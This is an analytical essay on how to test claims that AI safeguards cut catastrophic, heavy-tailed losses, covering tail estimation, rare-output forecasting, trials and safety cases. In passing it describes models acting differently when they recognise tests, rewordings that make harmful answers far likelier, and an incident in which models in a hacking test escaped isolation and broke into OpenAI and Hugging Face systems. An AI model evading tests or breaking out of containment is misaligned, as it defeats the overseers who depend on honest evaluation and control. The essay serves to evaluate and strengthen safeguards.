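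Suppose, as before, that extreme events account for 71 percent of the harm and that safeguards can cut the harm from any cause by 90 percent. If two causes produce 80 percent of the extreme harm, guarding against those two removes 51 percent of all harm (0.71 × 0.8 × 0.9). If 20 causes contribute equally, guarding against two of them removes about 6 percent (0.71 × 0.1 × 0.9), even though the losses are just as concentrated in extreme events.

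There is some reason to expect shared causes in cyber security. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* that the largest losses must involve many organisations at once, linked by common technology or supply chains. In 2024, for example, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many of its customers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes how the same thing can happen with AI if many companies build on one model and it fails, causing losses at all of them at the same time. This is bad for insurers, who rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but it is more hopeful for prevention because the model's developer could protect all of those companies at once.

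A safeguard can also limit the size of an event without preventing it. In the example with an index of 1.05, capping every loss at 1,000 units would remove 67 percent of the expected harm. At an index of 2, the same cap would remove only 0.05 percent. A company uses this kind of safeguard when it releases an update to a few customers first and waits to see whether it works. The company doesn't have to know what the fault will be, but the fault must appear early and the company must be able to stop the update.

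Neither approach works for every heavy-tailed risk, as the two costliest nuclear accidents, with their very different causes, show.

### Whether AI losses are heavy-tailed

Nobody can yet estimate the likelihood of extreme losses from AI agents directly from loss data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure these agents, uses loss sizes from assumed scenarios because systematic records of insurance claims don't exist. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that AI incidents seem to be getting rarer per use while the largest losses per incident are growing. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the extremes, which is plausible but is a forecast rather than a measurement of the tail.

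The evidence from neighbouring fields is stronger. Chen and Wang cite studies that put the tail index at 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and below 1 for pandemic deaths. Wars also fit infinite-mean models well. Bank losses from fraud, errors and system failures had indices from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Several of the catastrophes people fear from AI are cyberattacks, pandemics or wars, and it would be surprising if AI made their tails much lighter.

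These estimates are less certain than they look. The standard method for fitting a tail comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, and has three steps:

1. Find the size above which the data seem to follow a power law (the family that includes the Pareto law), and estimate the exponent from the events above it.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law and fit each of them in the same way. If the real data fit worse than at least 90 percent of the artificial sets, reject the law.
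3. Compare the fit with alternatives, such as a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve.

(Their exponent is the tail index plus 1, which is easy to miss when comparing studies.)

Clauset and colleagues applied this to 24 data sets that people had suspected of following power laws, and could reject the law for seven. For most of the rest, a power law was plausible, but so were other distributions. They found the evidence truly convincing only for the frequency of words in English. Deaths in terrorist attacks had a tail index of about 1.4 and the intensity of wars about 0.7, but both could also have been log-normal. With only 100 observations, the test typically couldn't distinguish a power law from an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail.

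Two distributions can give similar probabilities for ordinary losses but very different ones for extreme losses. For example, a Pareto law and a log-normal distribution can both give a loss above 10 a chance of 1 in 10 and a loss above 100 a chance of 1 in 100. The Pareto law then makes a loss above 10,000 about 20 times as likely as the log-normal does, and a loss above 1 million about 26,000 times as likely. A record without losses much above 100 would provide little evidence about which distribution was right.

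Even if analysts know that losses follow the Pareto law, they may not know its index precisely enough. The standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of events. With 500 events and an estimated index of 1.05, the 95 percent range runs from about 0.96 to 1.14. At the top of that range, events above 1,000 account for 38 percent of the expected harm, while at the bottom the expected harm is infinite.

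Henderson and colleagues used the same method on cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to help find more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. Because the claims didn't show full economic losses, they ranked the events by number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The ranking seems reasonable, since all four events known to have cost about $1 billion or more were in the top ten.

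The number of victims was consistent with a power law with a tail index of 0.74. At that index, events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare. If harm is proportional to the number of victims, each tenfold range of sizes adds about 1.8 times as much expected harm as the range below it. A log-normal distribution and a power law that tapers off both fitted slightly better, but the differences were too small to be meaningful.

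Henderson and colleagues extend the law to estimate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data will happen about once in 206 years on average, with losses of up to about $200 billion. They find this reassuring because insurers have coped with natural disasters on that scale. But the standard deviation around that average is 621 years, and the law does poorly in a simple check against history. It implies an event ten times as large as the biggest in the data about once in 28 years, while a list of past cyber catastrophes includes nine from the past 28 years. Henderson and colleagues point out that 82 percent of the losses on that list came between 1998 and 2004. They may be right that those years were unusual, but if so, five years of claims are a poor guide to a different period.

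### Forecasting rare model behaviour

AI researchers have an advantage over insurers because they can run the same model thousands of times and estimate how often it will do something dangerous before it does so in public.

If each answer has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, a test with 1,000 questions will probably find nothing, but a service that answers 500,000 questions will almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from small tests.

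Researchers first estimate, for each test question, the probability that the model will give a particular harmful answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the danger often comes from the few highest. After a mathematical transformation, the ten highest fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of questions. For example, researchers can use the worst 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 questions to predict the worst 1 in 100,000.

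The method worked fairly well on questions about making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the question-set sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and the method made them 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution, so the choice of tail made a large practical difference here too.

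Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that asking a model each question only once can miss most of the questions it sometimes answers harmfully. They tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when asked each one 10,000 times. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but reached 64 percent, so models with the same harmful-answer rate on one try can have different rates over repeated tries.

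Collecting 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues built a version of each model that misbehaves more readily. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to give each one. The estimated probability for the original is 50 ÷ 500 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing for similar accuracy. It requires access to the model's internals, which most outsiders don't have, and it relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

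Both methods could give much better estimates of how often a safeguard fails, but they don't estimate how much harm the bad outputs cause. People send popular models billions of queries a day, whereas Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only for query sets up to 1,000 times as large as the original. They think the method would extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked.

### What happens when the risks change

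When losses are heavy-tailed, researchers need long records to capture enough extreme cases, but older records become less useful when risks change quickly. In the example with an index of 1.05, one incident in 1,400 is extreme. To collect 30 extreme cases and see which causes are common among them, researchers would need about 42,000 incidents, which would take about 85 years at 500 incidents a year.

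A claim about safeguards can become false much sooner, even if every safeguard keeps working. Suppose a set of safeguards removes 72 of 100 points of risk, and then a new pathway they don't cover adds 100 points. The safeguards still remove 72 points, but that is now 36 percent of the total, and the remaining risk has risen from 28 points to 128. The change can also be gradual. If the three guarded pathways in the earlier example stay the same while the 20 unguarded points double every year, the reduction falls from 72 percent to 60 after one year, 45 after two and 30 after three.

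Changing risks can also raise the percentage of harm that safeguards remove while making people less safe. If the harm in the three guarded pathways doubles and the unguarded part stays the same, the safeguards remove 144 of 180 points, or 80 percent, but the remaining harm rises from 28 points to 36.

There is good reason to expect shifts like these. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original results showed time horizons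 doubling every four months, or growing about eightfold a year, and that the update found some abilities still improving exponentially. Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another METR report, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

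An eightfold longer time horizon doesn't mean eight times the harm. The trend matters more for how risk is divided among pathways, because models improve faster at some tasks than others. Newsroom America also reports that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at tasks whose results a computer can check. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful, though the newest models had gone from clearly below the required standard to borderline above it within a year. Attackers can test a method of breaking into a computer by trying it, so cyberattacks may account for a growing share of AI risk before pathways that depend more on judgement do. If models then catch up on judgement, the shares would shift again.

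Even specialists find these shifts hard to forecast. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the figure would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The 95 percent range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, so anyone who uses such measurements to update a list of safeguards will sometimes react to noise.

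### Attackers and models that adapt

Safeguards themselves cause some changes in risk. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer with the original wording and a 19 percent chance with the most effective rewording. An attacker would need about a million tries on average with the original wording, but only about five with the better one.

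A forecast based on last year's questions can be accurate for people who behave as they did last year but badly wrong for people who look for weak points. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study attackers who adapt, or differences between test questions and real ones, so their method can give only limited support to a claim about determined attackers.

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test causes a similar problem. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and misbehaves in one in 10,000 of those, but in one in 100 real tasks. Researchers would measure a rate of about one in 900, a ninth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. A better statistical model of the tail wouldn't help either, because most of the rare failures would be missing from the sample.

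Jones and colleagues suggest continuously updating forecasts with data from real use, which would reduce the mismatch. Developers could then see the highest probabilities rising and act before a failure occurred. This could work well for dangers that gradually become more likely over many conversations, but it would give much less warning of an attack that someone tries only once, or of a model that behaves well until it gets an unusual opportunity.

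## How such a claim could be tested

The most direct way to test a claim about safeguards is to put them in place and count the harm that still happens. This works well for frequent harms but takes far too long for catastrophes.

If an event has the same chance p of happening every year, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5 percent likely, so they can't rule out rates up to about 3/n. Twenty years without a disaster therefore rule out only rates above about 14 percent a year.

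The experts in the pandemic forecast thought two packages of safeguards would lower the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic to 0.4 percent. Confirming a rate below that would take about 750 years without such an epidemic (3 ÷ 0.004). Even ruling out the 1.25 percent they expected without the safeguards would take 240 years. Those years without an epidemic also wouldn't show that the safeguards had prevented one, because the baseline risk might have been low all along.

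### The same limit in critical software

Engineers who write software for aircraft and reactors faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, so the target isn't absurd. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that testing can't confirm that software meets it. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

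Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because testers find the most frequent faults first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew only 3.7-fold. Patching jailbreaks one at a time probably brings diminishing returns too.

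Systems that act rarely and that people can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month, which takes a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard. Some AI safeguards may be like this, since a filter might rarely receive a real weapons request, while testers can run thousands of imitations in a day. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. They warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the method of checking answers are trustworthy.

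### Starting with prior evidence

One reply is that assessors rarely start with no opinion. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated how much an assessor's starting opinion matters for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about one fatal accident per 92 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe. An assessor who was already 90 percent sure that the car was 100 times safer than a human would need only 69 million miles, but one who was 10 percent sure would need 476 million.

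With this method, the assessor starts from the one belief they can justify and assumes the worst about everything else. In the worst case, a car that misses its target is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, so the miss is hard to detect. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that the car meets its target, which is odds of 9 to 1. To become 95 percent sure, or 19 to 1, they need enough safe miles to multiply the odds by 2.1 (19 ÷ 9). An assessor who starts out only 10 percent sure, or 1 to 9, needs enough to multiply the odds by 171.

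By the same method, someone who was 90 percent sure that safeguards had cut the yearly risk of an epidemic to 0.1 percent would need about 250 years without an epidemic, instead of 750, to be 95 percent sure that the risk was below 0.4 percent. This is still impractical, and the initial confidence needs a basis. For a car, the basis might be a simple backup system that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, which engineers can verify separately. For the epidemic, much of the confidence would come from experts like those who made the forecast, so the test would partly rely on the kind of judgment it was meant to check.

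Evidence also loses value when the system or its surroundings change. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) try to count part of the earlier evidence when a car stays the same but the season changes. In their example, an assessor is 90 percent sure that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, so a thousand winter scenarios without a failure count as about 120 summer ones. The method doesn't yet cover changes to the model itself, which AI developers often make.

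A developer might argue instead that its safeguards have worked on every previous model. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of record. If all n attempts so far have succeeded and there is no other evidence, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successful models would give 11/12, leaving about an 8 percent chance that the safeguards fail on the next. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

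### Trials for frequent harms

A company can test safeguards against frequent harms in months by giving them to a randomly chosen half of its users. If the unprotected half has 200 incidents and the protected half has 40, the safeguards have cut incidents by 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 72 to 86 percent. The ratio of the two counts is 0.2, and the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/200 + 1/40), or 0.173. Dividing and multiplying 0.2 by e^(1.96 × 0.173) gives an interval of 0.14 to 0.28 for the ratio, which corresponds to the 72 to 86 percent reduction.

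Counts of five and one would also be an 80 percent reduction, but useless safeguards would produce a result at least that good about 11 percent of the time. The calculation also treats incidents as independent. If each attacker causes ten incidents, the comparison is really between 20 attackers and four, and the range widens to 41 to 93 percent.

The two groups can affect each other, which researchers call spillover. Suppose each group would have had 200 incidents without the safeguards, and the safeguards block 160 of them in the protected group. A quarter of the blocked incidents happen anyway because the attackers open new accounts that land in the unprotected group. The unprotected group then has 240 incidents and the protected group has 40, which looks like an 83 percent reduction. But the safeguards prevented only 120 incidents, or 60 percent of the 200 expected in the protected group.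 Assigning whole countries or client companies to each group, instead of single accounts, would make this switching less common. The company would also need data from banks or the police to notice attackers who moved to a rival's product.

Withholding a safeguard from half of the users is easiest to defend when people disagree about whether it works or whether it blocks too many legitimate requests, and when the company can repair any harm. Turning off a filter that already seems to stop weapons requests would be indefensible, however much researchers might learn.

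A staggered release avoids part of this problem because everyone eventually gets the safeguard, in a random order. If ten regions get it one week apart, the company can compare protected regions with those still waiting in the same week, so a general rise in attacks doesn't distort the result. A company can also limit how many people it exposes at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which operators keep early deployment small and use each period of safe driving to support a prediction about the next one.

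### Testing the assumptions separately

Researchers can test the six assumptions behind the claim (concentration, foresight, effectiveness, displacement, independence and stability), even though they can't run a trial with a catastrophe as the outcome. Failing one of these tests can refute the claim, but passing all of them wouldn't prove it.

Developers can switch safeguards off in a test environment to find out what each one adds, but doing this one at a time can mislead them. Suppose attacks succeed 50 percent of the time with two safeguards off, and 10 percent of the time with either one or both on. Starting with both on, switching off either one makes no difference, so each looks useless, but only because the other stops the same attacks. Testers therefore need to try every combination. If these two safeguards failed independently, only 2 percent of attacks would get past both (0.5 ×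 0.2 × 0.2), so the 10 percent result shows that they don't.

OpenAI has run a simpler comparison on a model that works on long tasks. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had taken misaligned actions, this time with new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is good evidence of improvement on known failures, but only weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new ones.

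To test foresight, someone who did not write the list of dangers has to look for what it leaves out. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that an AI system is dangerous, and that regulators weigh it against the developer's argument, as in a trial. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He wanted evaluators to concentrate on how a system might fail.

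Two outside teams working separately could also estimate how many serious pathways to harm both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 pathways, the second finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The second team has found two thirds of the first team's pathways. If it has also found two thirds of all pathways, its 10 imply a total of 15, so the combined list of 14 is missing one. If only four were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, and the combined list of 18 would be missing 12. This method underestimates the total when both teams think alike, as people trained in the same field often do.

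Developers may also tune their safeguards to familiar attacks. An outside institute could write new attacks, keep them secret until the developer has finished the safeguards, and then run them. If the safeguards stop 95 percent of familiar attacks but only 50 percent of secret ones, the 95 percent figure is a poor guide to how well they would stop future attacks.

Testing displacement requires giving testers a goal and letting them use any AI model they like. Suppose 60 out of 100 testers reach the goal using a company's model when it has no safeguards. With safeguards, six succeed using that model and 24 succeed by switching to an open-weight one. The safeguards have cut successes on the company's model by 90 percent, but total successes by only half.

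Near misses and other precursors are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. If a disaster requires three failures in a row, and each of the first two has a one in ten chance of leading to the next, the first failure is 100 times as common as the disaster. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a serious precursor from 2026, in which models in an internal hacking test, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

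According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. One such case refutes the idea that a company can always tell in advance which safeguards a model needs. A count of precursors is harder to interpret, because it can rise when detection improves. OpenAI wants its new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and could test this by planting such activity at random times.

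Analysts can also record their predictions before they see a result, as a panel did before the laboratory trial with novices. A developer that predicts an 80 percent reduction and measures 40 percent has good reason to doubt its other estimates. Researchers could also take a ranking from 2024 and calculate how much of the serious harm since then came from the dangers at the top. If the top three were supposed to cause 80 percent of that harm but caused 40 percent, either the ranking was wrong from the start or the risks have changed. This check works only for harms that happen often enough to count.

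When the inputs are mostly guesses, analysts can check whether changing them would change which safeguard looks best. Suppose safeguard A removes 90 percent of the harm from small events and 10 percent of the harm from large ones, while safeguard B removes 20 percent and 60 percent, respectively. A removes more harm overall only if large events cause less than about 58 percent of all harm. Estimates of that share vary widely with assumptions about the most extreme events, so nobody could confidently say which safeguard is better.

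By late 2026, developers and institutes had publicly run parts of this programme, mostly to test effectiveness.

| Test | Assumptions it checks | Closest public example for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised or staggered release | Effectiveness; displacement if researchers also track other products | No well-known trial that measures real harm |
| Switching safeguards on and off | Effectiveness, independence | Anthropic's replay of saved attacks against one classifier and then two; OpenAI's replay of misaligned actions |
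| Dangers chosen by outsiders | Foresight, concentration | GAO's covert requests for attack plans, some on subjects the weapons classifiers don't cover |
| Secret threats | Foresight, effectiveness | Anthropic's tests with jailbreak methods absent from the training data, though not secret from the company |
| Free choice of tools | Displacement | No well-known example |
| Precursors and near misses | Effectiveness, foresight | Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts |
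| Forecasts before results | Effectiveness | The panel's forecasts for the novice trial, which tested AI's help and not a safeguard |
| Old rankings against later harm | Concentration, foresight, stability | No well-known example |
| Rankings under changed assumptions | Concentration | A proposal from researchers who study risk models |

### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a company claims that three safeguards will remove at least 70 percent of the expected loss from unauthorised actions by its coding agents over the next six months. The safeguards are isolated computing environments, live monitoring, and human approval of irreversible actions. The claim covers losses of up to $1 million per event, and larger losses get a separate test. The company and two outside groups could test it in five steps:

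1. The company publishes the claim before the trial, along with its method for pricing losses and the baseline, which is the same agents with ordinary permission settings. It also names the pathways it expects to matter most, such as 40 percent of the loss from deleted data, 25 percent from leaked passwords and 15 percent from access to outside systems.
2. An independent institute randomly assigns 400 customer teams doing low-stakes work to the three safeguards or the baseline for 12 weeks. Reviewers price each incident without knowing which group the team was in.
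3. The institute also counts losses from any other AI tools the teams use, because people who dislike asking for approval may switch.
4. A separate group writes 60 secret scenarios that could each cause a loss above $1 million. It runs each one 50 times in a simulated environment, with every combination of the three safeguards.
5. The institute publishes the results, whatever they are.

The claim passes if the whole 95 percent range for the reduction in losses is above 70 percent, and fails if the whole range is below it. If the range includes 70 percent, the claim remains unproven. If every incident cost the same, a trial with 200 incidents without the safeguards and 40 with them would narrowly pass. Real losses vary from one incident to another, so the trial would probably need more incidents.

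Suppose losses from the company's own agents fall from $2 million to $400,000, but people who switch to other tools cause another $300,000 in losses. The safeguards have removed 80 percent of the loss where they apply, but only 65 percent overall. If the trial is large enough that the whole uncertainty range for the overall reduction is below 70 percent, the company's claim is false. The company could also be right about the overall reduction but wrong about how concentrated the losses were, for example if half of the baseline losses came from pathways it hadn't named.

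The separate test for large losses has 3,000 runs but only 60 scenarios, and 50 runs of the same scenario aren't 50 different threats. If all three safeguards are on and no run ends in a large loss, up to 5 percent of new scenarios could still defeat the safeguards (3 ÷ 60, by the 3/n rule), even if they resemble those in the test. Applying the rule to the 3,000 runs instead would put the failure rate below 0.1 percent and make the result look stronger than it is. A single scenario that reliably gets past all three safeguards would refute a claim that they fail independently.

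The result expires after six months. The company must repeat the test sooner if it introduces a new model, gives the agents new permissions or changes a safeguard. It must also retest after a loss above $1 million or a month with at least twice the expected number of near misses. If the company expects ten a month, 20 or more would occur by chance in only about 0.3 percent of months. The company can't skip a retest by judging a new model too weak to be dangerous, because OpenAI misjudged a model in that way before the Hugging Face incident.

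### Safety cases

Someone then has to combine the results and decide whether they support the claim. A natural way to do this is with a safety case, a kind of structured argument that several AI companies have begun to adopt. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In established industries, a safety case typically includes an assessment of how much confidence the argument deserves, and engineers maintain it throughout the system's life.

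A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones that people can check. In Clymer and colleagues' example for misuse safeguards, one claim is that the AI can cause the harm only by helping novices along one pathway. This is the concentration assumption in its strongest form, and an outside team could refute it by finding a second pathway. Other claims are that the red team (the people paid to get past the safeguards) is more competent than real novices, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the company will keep the safeguards in place. If one of these claims is false, a reader can trace which conclusions depended on it.

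Developers can also use the format to record doubts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case with a table of "defeaters", or reasons why a step might be wrong. One open defeater is that nobody had derived the main target, a risk of 1 in 10,000, or assessed how confident to be in it. Another is that restrictions on the use of AI agents might lead to forbidden use that goes undetected, much like the switching in the coding trial. A regulator can use the list to see where to ask for more evidence.

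A safety case can become outdated as soon as its evidence does. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues propose that approval last for a limited period, that auditors keep checking the argument, and that regulators revoke approval as soon as new evidence invalidates it. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), constant updating is difficult because live systems produce too much evidence for people to process, a change in the AI's behaviour can require a new argument, and the work has no common standards for automation. Fixed expiry dates and a few clear triggers would be cruder than constant updating but easier to enforce.

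OpenAI argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Bu's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the company's own guidelines, which OpenAI was still putting into practice. Under these guidelines, the training team writes a safety argument, a colleague then writes a dissenting report with a separate risk assessment, and the team must respond. Several senior leaders each have a veto. If someone finds a new flaw that might invalidate the argument, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all affected training. After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find the cause, including some that remove parts of the training process, and OpenAI publishes the conclusions.

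These rules include several of the tests above, but the dissenting colleague and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI. A risk case written by outsiders would be a stronger check, especially if they could choose which dangers to investigate.
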